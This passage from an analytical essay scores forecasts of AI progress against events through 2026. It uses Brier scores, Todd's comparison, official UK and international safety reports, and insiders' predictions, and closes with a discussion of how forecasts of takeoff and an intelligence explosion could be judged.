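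Lobbying budgets cannot show which accusation is right, because firms that want takeoff on the agenda and firms that want it off can both hire lobbyists. Bloomberg's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that AI lobbying in the United States reached a record $130 million in 2025, with millions each from Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, and that OpenAI and Anthropic set their own records in early 2026.

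A company's public position can also change. By December 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that superintelligence would come soon. Giella reports that Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Clegg had left Meta by then, and the company had staked its future on building superintelligence, so the change may reflect new evidence, new staff or a new business plan.

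Anthropic and Meta both reviewed a draft of the 2026 safety report, and publishing their comments could settle much of the argument. Anthropic is likely to have asked for stronger wording on research automation if Sacks is right, while companies that oppose regulation are likely to have asked for weaker wording if the opposite charge is right.

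## How insiders' and official expectations have fared against events

Since 2023, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, while company leaders have tended to predict milestones somewhat too early. Official reports contain few predictions specific enough to check.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a date, a probability, and an outcome that people on both sides would recognise. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had put the probability of that outcome at 2.3% and specialists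 at 8.6%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold in time, so their score is (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. The specialists gave it 8.6%, so theirs is (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. If AI had failed to win gold in time, both groups would have scored below 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0.

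One bad score doesn't prove much. Events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so even an excellent forecaster will sometimes get a terrible score. Questions also vary in difficulty, which the blog Entropic Thoughts adjusts for by subtracting the score that other forecasters got on the same question. By that method, the superforecasters did about 0.12 worse than the specialists on the Olympiad.

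Nobody can check a forecast against events if it says only that something "could" happen or is "plausible". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that decades of progress could happen in years, which will hold whether or not it happens. Their four scenarios for 2030 run from a stall to human-level AI, so almost any outcome short of a completed takeoff will resemble one of them. Forecasts this broad can't be shown wrong, but they can't earn credit for being right either. Bengio and colleagues report that events since the January 2025 edition had been largely consistent with the rapid progress described there, but that edition had also allowed for slow and extremely rapid progress, without choosing among the three.

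Conditional projections are almost as hard to test against events. Bengio and colleagues project what AI will do by 2030 if it keeps improving at its current rate. If the rate changes, the condition fails and the projection is not, strictly speaking, wrong. A minister planning for 2030 will probably still read it as a forecast, so it makes sense to score it as one.

### Todd's comparison

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and joined the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel in August 2025. The comparison covers forecasts by Todd and by the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public, as well as a survey of AI researchers and the scenario *AI 2027*.

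Todd compared each group's central forecast with the result and did not calculate Brier scores. Several of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, more than two months after Todd wrote, but the best score on a test can only rise, so forecasts that were already too low would still be too low at the end of the year.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
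| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most people about 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher, about 2054 | September 2026 |

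The expert forecast of 14% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which reported a result of 33%, lower than the one Todd reported. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the two results may refer to different sets. Both are more than double the forecast.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The worst forecast was for mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences were surveyed about it in December 2024, and their median answer was about 28 years too late. Todd had given a similar achievement a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, for a Brier score of about 0.86.

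Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. When a leader promised something within six months, six to 18 months would have been a good estimate, so the wait could still be three times as long as promised. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has shown, a forecast of one to two years would mean one to six years.

Todd traced the errors in the earlier forecasts to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also thought about progress in percentage points. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

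There are reasons to discount Todd's verdict a little. Critics had accused Todd of believing company hype, so Todd had reason to welcome a finding that the hype was roughly right. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and many concern tests on which AI improved quickly. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption lags far behind new methods, although the revenue figures fit it less well.

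### Two other scorecards

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute scored its 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about AI's results in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On these four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. If we treat each as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for specialists, both far worse than answering 50% every time.

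Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple algorithm that extended the existing trend. The participants also did not underestimate technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would take out of the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

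The success of the trend algorithm partly vindicates official writers, since Bengio and colleagues also extended a trend, though an outdated one.

Epoch AI reported much better forecasts from the 421 people who predicted AI's progress in 2025. This group's median date for machines that surpass people at every task was 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of machine-learning research, where 1 is human expert level, they forecast 1.1 and the best model got 1.13. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They also expected three leading companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

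The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong for 2025 but fits forecasts for 2026 better. The 421 forecasters mostly came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and many shared the safety community's outlook. When forecasting test results a year ahead, that outlook seems to have helped them more than general forecasting skill helped the superforecasters, though the two groups answered different questions at different times.

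### Official statements since 2023

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), one of several papers Britain published for the Bletchley Park summit that November. The paper called it "almost certain" that leading models would become more capable over the next few years, provided developers still had the data, chips, money and skills. That was correct, but few people would have disputed it. The experts' dates for AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, so no event could contradict the range.

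GO-Science also warned that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. Readers who discounted company leaders' forecasts for this reason would have been right that the forecasts were overstated, but Todd's evidence suggests that a large discount would have been less accurate than no discount.

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* deliberately omits any largely benign future, because most of the experts consulted thought governments would have to intervene to control the risks. The scenarios are meant for testing policies, so a benign outcome in 2030 would not prove them wrong. The UK government's main discussion paper for the summit leaves out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so progress in those systems can't be used to judge the paper's accuracy.

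The next table grades the clearest claims. "Late" means the event happened before the expected date, and "early" would mean it had not happened by then.

| Date | Source | Expectation | What had happened by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GO-Science | More capable models within a few years | Large gains on most tests | Right |
| October 2023 | GO-Science, citing surveys | An even chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2068 | No agreed arrival | Open |
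| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | Software tasks of several hours by 2027–28, at 80% success | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 | Late |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | Software tasks of several days by 2030, at 80% success | Not yet shown | Open |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, citing forecasters | An even chance of 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 94% in September 2026 | Late |
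| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, citing forecasters | Driverless vehicles still in limited use in 2030 | Deadline not reached | Open |

The official writers took both claims marked "late" from published work and repeated its errors. The task lengths came from METR's trend, and the mathematics scores came from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute.

AI will probably also handle tasks of several days earlier than forecast. Going from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to 16 hours, or two working days, would take about 2.4 doublings. AI would get there by about October 2027 even at the report's own pace of seven months per doubling, and by early 2027 at four months per doubling.

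Another forecast for 2030 will be hard to score because Bengio and colleagues give two versions of it, and one could prove right and the other wrong. In their summary of section 1.3, they write that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A few paragraphs later, they write that it could grow about 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. At fivefold growth a year, computing power would grow 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five, so the two figures may have different starting dates or allow for different limits.

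Bengio and colleagues also list things that, according to most experts, AI could not do, including solving mathematical and scientific problems that need novel insight. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave each of five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems in research mathematics without human help. The best system solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, at a cost of $36, and the five systems solved all ten between them. A month earlier, OpenAI had published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. The list described current limits and was not a forecast, but a central item on it was no longer true while the report was still the latest annual edition.

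### Insiders' hits and misses

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code". The forecast was about code in general, and its deadline passed that September. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic was over 80% in May 2026, so the forecast had still not come true eight months after the deadline, even at the company where it should have been easiest to meet. Amodei later said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, then qualified the remark when the interviewer pressed him.

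Anthropic might have passed 90% by September 2026, 18 months after the forecast and just inside Todd's range. The forecast was clearly wrong, but only about timing, and its error was much smaller than the researchers' 28 years.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and found that only one, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The four misses are Amodei's forecast about code and three others in the table below. This seems to contradict Todd, but the website marks a prediction as missed whether it comes true a month late or never. It also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are usually the boldest, and five are too few to estimate a general success rate.

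The scenario *AI 2027* is a better test because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026. They were grading their own work, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, and Todd reached a similar conclusion.

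| Date | Insider | Prediction | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Hospitals still need them | Early |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Growing use by programmers, little elsewhere | Early, but disputable |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Early |
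| Before 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Models still failed at ordinary office work | Early |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Early |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Right |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion | Late |
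| July 2025 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Rapid progress on unsolved mathematics | Hundreds of open problems solved by October 2026 | Right |

Insiders often hedge their predictions, as official writers do. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, which no outcome could prove wrong, so a strict scorer would leave the prediction out. Amodei's statement that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" cannot be proved wrong either.

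A goal with a clear deadline is still hard to check if the company judges whether it was met. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and that month Jakub Pachocki called Astra the intern he had been waiting for. There was no agreed test for an intern, so outsiders can neither confirm nor reject his claim.

### Pace and takeoff

Most of these forecasts concern how good AI would be by a certain date, or how much money it would make. They help to show when a takeoff might start, but not how long it would last. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate the two separately. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's medians were 2029 for AI that could do all coding and about a year from there to superintelligence. Lifland's were the early 2030s and about two years. Neither median is quite a fast takeoff, and the co-authors disagreed about its speed by a factor of two even though they had graded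 the same results.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's calculation shows how much an estimate of takeoff can depend on the assumed pace of progress. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts a takeoff that runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. This method lengthens the takeoff in the same proportion as the wait before it, but a slow year for test scores might delay the start without slowing what follows. Lifland and Kokotajlo treat the result only as a first estimate, before they adjust for slower growth in computing power and staff.

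Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measure most closely related to takeoff, how much AI speeds up AI research, was among those that fell behind the scenario's predictions for 2025. The main reason was that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of the year. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted. An average across all the measures can hide this difference.

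Fast progress is some evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming if such progress is more likely when one is coming than when it isn't. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 10% chance and thinks the test scores of 2025 and 2026 had a 60% chance of occurring if one is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the scores should raise their estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the scores were equally likely either way, for example because companies' heavy spending on chips would have improved AI quickly regardless, the estimate should stay at 10%.

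We also cannot identify the best takeoff forecasters from their record on test scores. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on settled questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later. A company leader who has been nearly right about AI's progress in programming may be no better than a sceptic at predicting whether AI will speed up its own development.

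No intelligence explosion has occurred yet, so nobody has a record of predicting one. If none comes by 2030, someone who gave it a 5% chance will get a Brier score of 0.0025, and someone who gave it 20% will get 0.04. Both scores are excellent, and the small gap between them would be weak evidence of whose judgement was better.

Forecasts of a smaller acceleration can be scored sooner. The pilot survey that Bengio and colleagues quote asked directly about six years of progress happening in two, but METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Scorers could use the Epoch AI index that the United Nations panel reproduced. On that index, the best systems gained 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards, so tripling the earlier rate would require about 24 points a year. Spending on chips could produce the rest of the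 increase without automated research, so scorers would also need data from inside the companies to tell the two causes apart.
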